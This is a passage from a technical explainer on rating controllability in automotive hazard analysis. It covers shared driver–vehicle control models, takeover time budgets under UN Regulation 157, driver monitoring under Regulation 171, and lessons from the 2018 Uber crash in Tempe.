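The item's boundary also complicates the rating. If the cameras, the modem and the control-room alarm belong to the item, the operator learns about the danger through the item's own mechanisms, and the analyst should leave those mechanisms out of the rating, as with a takeover request. If another company runs the control room, the manufacturer might describe the same equipment as an external measure. That contractual change doesn't make the vehicle safer, so the analyst should be reluctant to grant credit on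 that ground alone.

When rating the risk, an analyst could count intervention by a remote driver who is continuously in control, using a controllability class that test results support. For an operator on call, C3 is the sensible rating, and the vehicle should be able to reach a safe stop without help. The operator can then deal with what follows.

### Control shared between driver and vehicle

A controllability class is a single judgement about a whole event, but the driver and the vehicle may share control differently from one task to the next. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) try to describe this division in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*. They extend an older model in which the driver alone controls the car. That model comes from MISRA, a British association for the reliability of vehicle software.

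The model has three levels of control, taken from the driving researcher John Michon: strategic (planning a route), manoeuvring (negotiating a junction) and control (steering and braking). A human, a machine or both may act at each level. The human and the machine interpret the surroundings separately, and differences between their interpretations can cause hazards. For example, a driver who sees a car edging over from the next lane brakes early, but adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, may not react until that car is well inside the lane. By then it may need to brake harder than its designers allow.

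Monkhouse and colleagues go through a list of driving tasks and identify who performs each one, who monitors it, and who is responsible for safety. They use "responsibility" to mean the ability to notice that a situation is becoming unsafe and act on it. With a Level 2 lane-centring system, the vehicle steers, the driver and vehicle both monitor the steering, and the driver is responsible for safety. With a traffic jam assistant, the vehicle performs and monitors the automated control tasks, while the driver and vehicle share responsibility for safety.

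An analyst can use these answers to find cases where credit for the supervisor's intervention is doubtful. In the traffic jam assistant, part of the responsibility for safety falls to a person who neither performs nor monitors the task, so it is unclear how that person would notice a fault. Monkhouse and colleagues class the assistant as Level 3 but also expect the driver to stay vigilant, which SAE International does not require at that level. The case for credit would be even weaker if the driver had stopped watching.

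The exercise also found tasks missing from the original list of driving tasks. A driver with automation has to decide when to use it and then monitor it, which requires knowing what it can do. Monkhouse and colleagues found that Audi offered a traffic jam assistant on both its Q2 and Q7 models, but only the Q7 could follow other cars around a stranded vehicle. A driver used to the Q7 might wait too long before intervening in a Q2. A supervisor capability requirement should therefore cover knowledge of the particular system as well as reaction time.

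The model does not produce a controllability class or a success rate. Monkhouse and colleagues acknowledge that it has no time element and came without a method for applying it, so an analyst cannot use it to determine whether four seconds are enough for a takeover. In her later thesis, Monkhouse added a safety case pattern and a hazard analysis method based on systems-theoretic process analysis. She tried them on several driving features, including a highly automated system that she analysed with engineers from Oxbotica. She calls the result a proof of concept and writes that practitioners still need to test it in product development.

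### Transferability and Predictability

Shinde and colleagues instead divide controllability into two parts for Levels 4 and 5, where there is no driver to share control with. One part concerns the vehicle's fallback, and the other concerns the people around the vehicle. Three of the six researchers work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, though the group presents the paper as personal research.

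They define Transferability as the vehicle's ability to pass control safely from its main driving system to a fallback, and to reach a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval. This interval is roughly the time a fault can last before it leads to a hazardous event. The classes run from T0, the best, to T3. Predictability is the extent to which other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to their own response. Its classes run from P0 to P3, and depend on four things:

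- whether the vehicle moves as people would expect in that situation
- how clear its intentions are
- whether its signals agree with its movements
- whether it brakes or swerves without a visible reason

The worst of the four results determines the class, so a vehicle that signals perfectly but keeps braking for no visible reason gets a poor rating.

Shinde and colleagues then combine the two classes into a "unified" controllability class:

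unified class = min(3, T + penalty)

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3. For example, if a driverless lorry reliably reaches the shoulder after a fault (T1), but cyclists often misjudge what it will do at certain junctions (P2), the unified class is C2, because T1 contributes 1 and P2 adds 1.

| Fallback | P0 or P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0: seamless and fully redundant | C0 | C1 | C2 |
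| T1: reliable, with reduced function | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| T2: partial or uncertain, perhaps only a stop in lane | C2 | C3 | C3 |
| T3: none that the vehicle can achieve | C3 | C3 | C3 |

Shinde and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and discuss alternatives. One, which they call conservative, is to take the worse of the two class numbers. It is stricter than their own formula for some vehicles with a T0 fallback, but more lenient for a vehicle rated T2 and P2, which would get C2 instead of C3. They have no accident data for choosing between the formulas.

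They also compare the fallback that engineers designed with the one the vehicle can achieve in a particular place. The gap is the achievable class number minus the designed one. Suppose engineers designed the lorry to reach the shoulder (T1), but roadworks have closed the shoulder, so the lorry can only stop in its lane (T2). The gap is 1, and the manufacturer must qualify the claim, gather more evidence or keep the lorry off such roads. If the gap is 2 or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the manufacturer changes the design or the operational design domain.

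The same comparison would suit human supervisors, though Shinde and colleagues do not make it. A manufacturer may design a system for a driver who takes over within a certain time, then find in tests that drivers do so on an empty road but not in dense traffic. The amount by which the driver's intervention lowers the rated risk should then depend on the traffic.

Predictability fits the present definition of controllability quite well, because a cyclist who anticipates the lorry and keeps clear is a person involved who avoids harm by reacting in time. Transferability departs from the definition because no person reacts. The fallback may also be one of the item's own safety mechanisms, which Becker and colleagues excluded from the hazard analysis. Lowering the controllability class because the fallback is good would be the same mistake as lowering it because the item has a backup sensor.

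Shinde and colleagues seem aware of this danger. They write that the unified class "does not replace the ISO 26262 Controllability classification", does not change the normal procedure for determining an ASIL, and is only supplementary evidence. Yet they also want analysts to enter it in the controllability column to inform the choice of class, and they associate a low unified class with a lower ASIL. Analysts could easily end up treating the unified class as the official rating. It is safer to report it separately, with the test results behind it, and not use it to change the official class.

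The T classes also lack the percentages that define the C classes. C1 means that at least 99% of people can usually avoid the harm, whereas T1 means only that the transfer usually succeeds in time. Shinde and colleagues base each T class on a lower confidence bound, which is the lowest success rate still compatible with the test data at a stated confidence. They leave the thresholds for each kind of vehicle and situation to later calibration. Until someone sets those thresholds, a T1 rating converted to C1 has no established link to the 99% that C1 requires.

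Neither research group has shown that its approach predicts how often a supervisor or a fallback prevents harm. Monkhouse's case studies examine whether analysts can describe shared control and find hazards in it, and Shinde and colleagues report no fault tests or observer studies of their own. In *Data Driven Quantitative Evaluation of Safety Controllability for Automated Vehicle*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced faults in tests and scored controllability from the vehicle's motion afterwards, using a method that weights several criteria against one another. Such a score can help engineers compare faults, but analysts still have to test people before lowering the rated risk because a supervisor can intervene.

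## Setting the time a driver has to take over

A Level 3 driver can prevent harm only if the takeover request comes early enough. The designer has to set a time budget, which runs from the request to the last moment anyone can still avoid the harm, and then show that nearly all drivers regain control within that time.

### The stages of a takeover

In the motorway example, the Level 3 driver is reading a book when the lane markings disappear. The takeover then goes through seven stages:

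1. The system detects that the markings are missing and that it cannot continue for long without them.
2. It issues the takeover request.
3. The driver notices the signal and looks up.
4. The driver works out where the lane runs, what the traffic is doing and why the request came.
5. The driver chooses what to do, such as holding the lane or slowing down.
6. The driver puts the book down, takes the wheel and begins to steer.
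7. The driver corrects the first movements until the car runs steadily.

The stages of a takeover overlap, since a driver may grip the wheel while still looking for the lane. Researchers can time hand and eye movements precisely, but they can only infer when the driver has understood the scene. In ISO's model, the takeover ends with a "fully stabilised vehicle", well after the driver first touches the wheel.

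The system's own delay shortens the budget. At 120 km/h, a system that needs half a second to confirm that the markings have gone travels 17 metres before it warns anyone. From the request onwards, the condition is:

time budget > time in which a share p of drivers complete stages 3 to 7

The value of p should be high. The 90% limit for C2 and the 99% limit for C1 are useful reference points, even though the takeover should normally not be included in the controllability rating.

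The average takeover time is not enough to set the time limit for drivers. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) cites a study by Dillmann and colleagues in which drivers took about 5.6 seconds on average to take over in non-urgent situations. Suppose the times have a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow drivers (both assumptions are invented for illustration). Then 90% of drivers take over within 8.8 seconds, and 99% within 13.8 seconds. A limit of 10 seconds, almost twice the average, would still be too short for about 6% of drivers.

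Engineers should time each driver's whole takeover sequence instead of timing the stages separately and adding the results. Adding the average times ignores slow drivers, while adding the 99th percentiles usually overstates the total because the driver who is slowest to look up is not always the slowest to steer.

### What Regulation No. 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h. The driver can activate them only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The rules below come from the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which lists changes up to June 2025, shows none to the takeover times. A Council of the EU list included No. 157 among the regulations that the UN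 forum might amend in June 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the forum then amended roughly 90 regulations, adding clarifications that keep them applicable to vehicles with automated driving systems. A manufacturer should therefore check the figures against the text in force when it applies for approval.

Under the regulation, the timing of a takeover request depends on how much warning the system has of an event. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, it must come as soon as the system detects the event. A failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation also requires an immediate request. The system must issue one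 too if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or is out of the seat for more than a second. If the driver is in the seat but seems unavailable, the system first gives a distinctive warning, then must issue a request if the warning has lasted 15 seconds.

| Time since the request | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both; stops films and similar activities on the car's own displays; keeps driving, more slowly if necessary |
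| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration unless the car is standing still |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| After that | Switches on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until the car stops or the driver takes over |

Under the 10-second rule, the minimal risk manoeuvre may start after 10 seconds at the earliest, and a manufacturer may wait longer. Hua and colleagues describe the rule as a time budget that the system must provide, which is broader than its wording. The rule does not guarantee that the car will be clear of danger for 10 seconds. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve at once, whatever the driver is doing. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, it may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately.

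A takeover request ends only when the minimal risk manoeuvre starts or the driver switches the system off. Drivers can switch it off with a button, or by steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough while holding the wheel. They can also simply take hold of the wheel, provided that the system confirms they are attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking at the mirrors or mainly at the road ahead.

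A driver who grabs the wheel and stares ahead could therefore end the request after three seconds without having worked out where the lane runs. The car must not then switch to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, although it may phase out its steering support, and automatic emergency braking stays on. The driver is now in stage 4 of the takeover and already controls the car.

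### How far ahead the system must know

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres per second, or 361 metres in 10 seconds. If its sensors first detect a stationary obstacle at 200 metres, the car will hit it about 5.5 seconds later unless someone acts.

The driver has much less than 5.5 seconds to take over, because the car also needs room to stop. Braking from this speed at 5 m/s², the rate above which United Nations rules class braking as an emergency manoeuvre, takes 130 metres. That leaves 70 metres, or 1.9 seconds, for the driver to look up, understand the situation and reach the brake. With full braking at 8 m/s², a plausible figure for a dry road, the car needs 82 metres and the driver has 3.3 seconds. Steering round the obstacle might allow a little more time, but only if the next lane is free.

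The regulation requires a system that drives at 130 km/h to have a sensor range of at least 150 metres. By the same calculation, braking at 5 m/s² has to begin within about half a second of detection. A driver reading a book could not react that quickly, so the regulation requires the system itself to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane.

A planned request needs far more distance. The car travels 361 metres during the 10 seconds, and if the driver does not respond, it needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². The request must come at least 524 metres before the event, unless the car slows down while it waits for the driver. Sensors with a range of 200 metres cannot provide that much warning, so the system needs a map or reports from other vehicles.

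The distance needed depends mostly on speed. At 60 km/h, the limit in the regulation's first version, the car travels only 201 metres during the 10 seconds and the stop combined, roughly the range of a good sensor. A manufacturer who raises the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h therefore can't assume that the old way of triggering takeover requests will still work.

| Event | Warning the system can have | Who deals with it |
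|---|---|---|
| The driver's exit, or a tunnel outside the operational design domain | Several kilometres, from the map | The driver, after a planned request |
| Rain that gradually gets heavier | Often a minute or more | The driver, while the car slows down |
| Missing lane markings | The range of the camera, unless the map shows them | The car at first, then the driver |
| Failure of one sensor | None | The car at first, using its other sensors, then the driver |
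| Stationary vehicle or fallen load | The range of the sensors | The car alone |
| Another car cutting in | Perhaps a second | The car alone |
| Loss of power or brake failure | None | The car, as far as it still can |

Missing markings and sensor failures are the difficult cases. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h when its camera detects that the markings end 100 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in three seconds. If the driver needs the full 10 seconds to take over, the car must steer without markings for the other seven, or 233 metres. A system that can follow only painted lines could not give this driver enough time. If the driver never responds, the car needs another 139 metres to stop. Where the markings are not visible, the regulation requires the car to stop along an appropriate path that takes account of the traffic and the road.

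### How long drivers take

Takeover times depend strongly on the conditions of the experiment. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues summarise its findings in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* Drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had no device in their hands, and when the request included sound or vibration as well as a visual signal. Age had no consistent effect.

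Drivers hurry in an emergency, so an experiment with a small time budget produces quick reactions, but these don't show that the budget is sufficient. Hua and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues in which shorter budgets led to faster but less effective takeovers. An engineer who looks only at reaction times would probably choose a budget that is too short.

Drivers who can choose their own pace are therefore a better guide to how long an unhurried takeover lasts. The 5.6-second average comes from such non-urgent requests, but some drivers took longer, and drivers in the same research became faster from one ride to the next. A result that pools first and later requests will underestimate the time needed by a new owner, whose first real request may come months after they buy the car.

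The quality of driving can also change independently of reaction time. In research by el Jouhri and colleagues, red ambient lighting shortened reaction times but did not improve drivers' perception or takeover performance. Vibrating displays did better in a review by Wang and colleagues, which associated them with both quicker responses and more frequent mirror checks during lane changes.

Some of the longest takeover times come from a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues. After the automation disengaged, drivers typically took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to drive stably again. Hua and colleagues say these times were long partly because drivers could not predict when the system would switch off. A clear request with an escalating warning should shorten the wait before drivers respond, but would not necessarily reduce the time they need to steady the car.

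Results from real roads are mixed. Eriksson and colleagues found faster responses on the road than in simulators, according to Bazilinskyy and colleagues. Road studies often use a "Wizard-of-Oz" vehicle, in which a hidden person drives while the participant believes, or pretends, that the car is driving itself. Recovery was still slow in one such study, where Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving.

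The 15 seconds of unusual glances after a takeover show that hands on the wheel are poor evidence of a finished takeover, so a requirement should set separate time limits for the first touch, the first deliberate action and stable control. The glances do not prove that the driving was unsafe, because a driver who has just taken over may have good reason to check the mirrors and dashboard more than usual.

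Simulators remain necessary for studying dangerous events, because experimenters cannot put a real stationary lorry in front of a participant travelling at 130 km/h. Road studies therefore mostly cover mild situations, with a hidden driver ready to prevent an accident. The shorter takeover times they measure may not apply when a driver looks up to find traffic braking ahead.

### What eight driving assessors wanted to know first

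In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors, who train examiners for the Dutch licensing authority, in a Wizard-of-Oz car in real traffic jams. The real driver sat out of sight in front, and each assessor sat in the back behind a dividing wall, with a dummy steering wheel, a live picture of the road and a tablet showing the system's state. The assessors took over by pressing two buttons on the dummy wheel, and said what they were thinking throughout.

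The sessions lasted 73 minutes on average. Across all sessions, there were 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and the assessors took over another 43 times without a request, often because the car was leaving large gaps or holding up other traffic. The study does not report takeover times, so it cannot show whether 10 seconds is enough, but it is useful for finding out what a driver has to do in that time.

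When a request came, the assessors wanted to check the mirrors and blind spots immediately. One said they needed to know the "space cushion" around the car and the possible ways out. The assessors also looked for the reason for the request and were puzzled when they could not see one. One thought he might have missed something, perhaps a motorcyclist. They also needed to know whether they or the system was driving. One had pressed the buttons too early, while the screen was changing, and thought the system had not reacted.

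A manufacturer could shorten this search by giving the reason, such as "lane markings missing". An assessor who knew the reason could look for the lane edge immediately instead of first searching for a hazard. The regulation requires only a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and explanatory text is optional.

A driver can respond quickly without being ready to take over. Another assessor reported pressing the buttons automatically when the screen turned red, while perhaps not being fully prepared. In a study of reaction times, that press might have counted as an excellent takeover.

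The assessors were probably much readier to take over than ordinary drivers. Most kept watching the road although the instructions allowed them to look away, and one attributed this to professional habit. Takeover requests also came roughly every seven minutes, which left little time to become absorbed in anything else. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used a large language model to identify themes in the transcripts. Other models found largely similar themes, but no human researchers coded the transcripts independently. The list of needs is plausible, but a study of eight experts cannot show how often ordinary drivers would have these needs.

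### Whether ten seconds is enough

A takeover time of 10 seconds has reasonable support in simple situations. In the research that Hua and colleagues review, Alms and Wagner found 7 seconds adequate even for drivers busy with another task. Lin and colleagues considered about 7 seconds acceptable and found the best takeovers with more than 10. Heinrich and colleagues reported in 2025 that 10 seconds can be enough for drivers to deal safely with a simple road blockage. Several studies suggest that drivers need about 6 to 10 seconds to form an adequate picture of the traffic.

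Kuehn and colleagues, however, argued in 2017 that 10 seconds may be too short for someone who is reading or working on a tablet. Both are ordinary activities in a Level 3 car, and the regulation's shutdown of films on the built-in screen does not affect a paper book or the driver's own tablet. The long recovery times in the work of Merat and Pipkorn and their colleagues also suggest that 10 seconds may be too short.

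The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. A driver may steer round a simple blockage after eight seconds and still need another ten before driving as smoothly and watchfully as usual. The time to the first manoeuvre may be the one that matters on a straight, quiet road, but the time to return to normal driving is more relevant in dense traffic near a junction, where the driver has to change lanes straight after taking over. Hua and colleagues conclude that no single takeover time is generally accepted, and that the criteria should depend on the surroundings, the driver's state and what else the driver is doing.

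Ten seconds is therefore a defensible minimum before the car begins to stop, but there is only weak evidence that 99% of drivers will be in stable control by then. A manufacturer that wants to rely on this figure should show that they will be, in the hardest situation in which the system will issue a request and with drivers who are reading or typing included.

### If the driver responds too late, or too soon

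Defenders of the 10-second rule have a strong reply, because the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not take over in time. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds, and the driver can still take over during the braking, so there are about 19 seconds between the request and a standstill. With the invented distribution used earlier, nearly 60,000 of every million requests at this speed would start a manoeuvre, but only about 1,000 would end in a complete stop. The real number of stops would probably be higher, because a driver who is asleep or ill may not respond at all.

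The reply does not cover drivers who respond before they understand the situation. Once a driver holds the wheel and looks ahead, the takeover request can end, and the car will not start a minimal risk manoeuvre just because the driver is still confused. Emergency braking may prevent a collision with the vehicle in front, but it will not keep the car in its lane on a road without markings. Designers can reduce the problem by setting a stricter test of attentiveness than a glance at the road.

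A driver who takes over late has a harder task than they would have had a few seconds earlier. Four seconds into the braking, the car has slowed from 130 to about 72 km/h, its hazard lights are flashing, and faster traffic is coming up behind.

If nobody takes over, the car may stop in a traffic lane. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who notices it from 200 metres away would reach it in 5.5 seconds, which is too little time for a takeover. The hazard lights help, but a lorry in between can hide them.

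How serious this is depends largely on the speed of the surrounding traffic. Hua and colleagues describe three Level 3 systems on sale in 2025, all for traffic moving at 60 km/h or less. The Mercedes-Benz and BMW systems stopped in their own lane, while Honda's could move to the outermost lane or the shoulder. The vehicles behind are already slow in a traffic jam but not on an open motorway, so the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

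A car that can change lanes may still have nowhere to go, because the shoulder may be missing or closed, or the next lane may be full. The lane change also brings its own risk, and United Nations rules accept smaller margins for it than for an ordinary lane change. They allow it to make an approaching vehicle brake at up to 3.7 m/s² instead of 3.0 m/s². When the car moves towards a slower lane or the shoulder, they also allow the gap between the two vehicles to shrink to the distance the car covers in half a second instead of a full second.

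The analyst should therefore rate the stopped car as a separate hazardous event, in which the drivers behind must react. The manufacturer should also estimate how often these stops will happen, since a stop that is acceptable once in a million requests may not be acceptable once in a hundred. The regulation permits the car to wait longer before braking, which would reduce the number of stops. On the road without markings, a car that can safely follow the traffic ahead for 20 seconds should probably do so. A car that has just lost its only forward camera should start to slow down much sooner.

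## Keeping the in-vehicle supervisor able to respond

A ten-second time budget does not help a driver who is asleep. A Level 2 driver gets no time budget and must already be watching the road when something goes wrong. Sensors in the car can detect only some of the ways drivers lose the ability to respond.

### How drivers become unable to respond

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, declines quickly. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three. Researchers still measure vigilance by missed signals and response times. Mackworth's subjects knew that double steps would come, but the driver of a good Level 2 car may go months without seeing an error.

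Distraction takes the driver's eyes, hands or thoughts away from driving. Researchers usually measure it from video, using the length of each glance away from the road and the total time spent looking away. A 2016 paper by Dingus and colleagues analysed 905 crashes from a US project that had filmed more than 3,500 people driving their own cars. Using a hand-held phone multiplied the odds of a crash by about 3.6. These drivers were mostly steering for themselves, so the car soon wandered during a long glance away, which could prompt them to look back. Lane centring removes this cue by keeping the car in the middle of its lane while the driver reads.

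Drivers get sleepier when they have little to do. A common measure of sleepiness is the proportion of time that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. In 2018, Owens and colleagues applied an eyelid measure to video of the minutes before 701 crashes from the same US project and found drowsy drivers in about 9% of them. Estimates from police reports had been 1% or 2%, probably because drivers who have just crashed are wide awake when the police arrive. Hua and colleagues list sleeping, leaving the driver's seat and using the system while drunk among the forms of misuse at Level 3.

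A driver who overtrusts the automation relies on it for something it cannot do. Overtrust usually comes from good experience with the system. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagines a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row; hardly any driver will have a foot ready to brake at the thousandth. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, but drivers' behavior when the automation fails is better evidence of it.

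Victor and colleagues ran such a test on a track in 2018. Seventy-six people each supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation did not react. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object although they were looking at it, some with their hands on the wheel. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to act. A success rate of 72% would put the event well inside C3, even though any gaze camera would have classed the drivers as attentive.

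Mode confusion is a mismatch between what the driver believes the system is doing and what it is actually doing. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, 2025) gives three causes. Drivers may misread the car's behaviour, for instance by thinking that cruise control is reacting to traffic when a hill has slowed the car. They may not know what the system can detect. Or they may fail to see the danger in how it works, for example by looking away from the road without realising that the car cannot handle a complicated merge.

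The on-road studies that van der Ploeg and colleagues review all used Tesla cars. Mica Endsley kept a record of six months of driving her own Model S, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the indicator lever, so several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes. Her record covers only one driver, so it can't show how often this happens to drivers in general. Banks and colleagues found frequent confusion among drivers who were alert and keen to stay in control, which suggests that attention alone does not prevent it. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, some drivers thought the car was steering when it was only controlling its speed, or doing nothing. They often learned of their mistake from the researchers or the car's movements rather than from the display. None of these episodes led to a hazard.

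Mode confusion is hard to measure because tiredness or distraction can also cause a late response. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe a method that combines a test of what drivers know about the system with records of their glances and driving. It gives more complete information than a questionnaire but takes longer.

### What driver monitoring can and cannot detect

| Sensor | What it can detect | What it can miss |
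|---|---|---|
| Torque or touch sensor in the steering wheel | Hands leaving the wheel | A weight hung on the wheel; a driver who holds the wheel and reads a phone |
| Camera that follows the eyes or head | A look away from the road | Eyes behind some sunglasses; a phone held just above the wheel; a driver who looks without understanding |
| Camera that measures eyelid closure | Long closures and slow blinks | Early sleepiness; daydreaming with open eyes |
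| Seat and belt sensors | An empty seat or an open buckle | A driver asleep with the belt fastened |

Combining sensors closes some of these gaps. A camera can catch a driver who has hung a weight on the wheel, and eyelid measurements can detect a sleeping driver whom the seat sensor registers as present. But no combination in the table measures whether a driver facing a stopped lorry has realised that it is stopped. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, acknowledges in its introduction that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

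Whole systems have done poorly in independent tests. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. The ratings cover warnings and emergency procedures as well as sensing, so they do not measure the share of inattentive drivers that each system detects, which a safety analysis needs along with the rate of false warnings.

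Because most drivers are attentive most of the time, even a low false-warning rate can produce many false warnings. Suppose that drivers are inattentive in 2% of all ten-second periods, and that a monitor detects 95% of those periods but also warns in 1% of the attentive ones (all three figures are invented). In 100,000 periods it gives 1,900 correct warnings and 980 false ones. About a third of the warnings are false, and drivers may learn to ignore the warnings or look for a way to silence them.

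A separate UN regulation, to be numbered 182, now covers systems that detect signs of fatigue and warn the driver. The forum adopted it by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*. A warning may wake a Level 2 driver, but it does little for one who stays asleep unless the car also slows down.

### Availability at Level 3

A driver using a Level 3 system may read, so the system cannot require the driver to watch the road. UN Regulation No. 157 sets a weaker requirement, that the driver be available. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two criteria have each confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, a deliberate movement of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. If the system can monitor fewer than two criteria,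 perhaps because sunglasses hide the eyes, it must warn the driver immediately. The manufacturer must justify its choice of criteria and time intervals with evidence.

Under these limits, a driver who falls asleep just after passing both checks could still count as available for another 30 seconds. The warning may then last 15 seconds before the takeover request, and the minimal risk manoeuvre normally starts at least 10 seconds after that. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 1.6 kilometres between the driver falling asleep and the request, and about 2 kilometres in total before it begins to stop.

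The car is still driving itself during those 2 kilometres, so the delay is harmless unless something goes wrong. If the lane markings disappear 20 seconds after the driver falls asleep, the system sends the request to a sleeping driver it still classifies as available. A manufacturer can shorten the interval, and a camera that continuously measures eyelid closure could detect sleep within a few seconds.

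Drivers who meet the availability criteria can also be in very different mental states. A driver bored by a magazine and a driver absorbed in a difficult email may blink and move in the same way, yet need different amounts of time to take over. The criteria therefore support a requirement that the driver is awake and in place, but not a claim about how fast that driver will understand the traffic.

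A 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would exempt lane keeping systems from this regulation if they have approval under the new UN regulation on automated driving systems. Their manufacturers would have to justify driver monitoring in the safety case instead.

### Attention at Level 2

Regulation No. 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The system must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether the eyes, or failing that the head, point towards an area that matters for driving. The instrument panel does not count as such an area. The original version sets these latest times for a driver who looks away above 10 km/h:

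| Time since the driver looked away | What the system must do | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 167 metres |
| 8 seconds | Escalate the request, with sound or vibration | 267 metres |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take direct control | 433 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 600 metres |

When the driver's hands are off the wheel, the first request to put them back must come after 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road. The request must escalate within another 10 seconds, and the car must begin to stop at most 10 seconds after that. If this happens more than once, the system must not switch on again until the driver next starts the car.

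In the motorway example, the car left its lane after about 1.7 seconds. The first request to look at the road can take about three times as long, so these warnings limit how long a driver stays inattentive but come too late to help one who is inattentive when the failure occurs. A driver could also repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance back for the minimum 0.2 seconds, keeping their eyes off the road 96% of the time. UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy against repeated short looks away but doesn't limit the total time a driver's eyes are off the road, so a compliance model should set a limit.

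The regulation also limits what the driver has to correct. Failures, system limits and system switch-off must remain controllable, allowing for the driver's reaction time. UNECE suggests limiting the steering output as one way to achieve this. The regulation also caps the force needed to override the steering at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. If the car also has an automated driving system, the displays for the two systems must be clearly distinguishable, which addresses one source of mode confusion.

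The original regulation, in force since 22 September 2024, left the paragraphs on hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres, such as lane changes, largely empty. The 01 series of amendments filled them, allowing cars to start manoeuvres themselves and to omit requests for the driver to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). Amendments that UNECE circulated in March 2025 became binding on 26 September 2025 after six months without an objection, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

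The forum adopted a 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). If the same six-month period applies, it cannot become binding before December 2026. A supplement to the 01 series, due for a vote in November 2026, would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel at speeds up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The proposed definition of these roads requires at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between the two directions, and no level crossings or junctions. A manufacturer should record which series and supplement its approval rests on, because the driver's duties differ between them.

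When the system initiates a lane change, the supervisor has to decide quickly whether to object. Under the original text, the system may not start a manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged, and should where possible announce the manoeuvre at least three seconds ahead. In that time the driver has to notice the message and check the mirror before deciding. The Dutch driving assessors wanted to check mirrors and blind spots before they took over, and three seconds leaves little time for that. A requirement for this role should include the time needed to veto a bad lane change.

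### Two crashes

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's automation detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, so it did not predict her path correctly. When it recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, a function meant to prevent needless braking delayed its response by one second.

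The safety driver had been looking down at a phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for weak oversight of its drivers. The company filmed them but rarely reviewed the recordings, and some months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one.

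The safety driver could not perceive the road while looking down. A five-second limit on looking away, like the one in Regulation No. 171, would hardly have helped, because the final look down lasted about five seconds. The safety driver had spent roughly a third of the trip looking down, so a limit on total time with eyes off the road, checked during the drive, would have exposed the problem long before Herzberg stepped on to the road.

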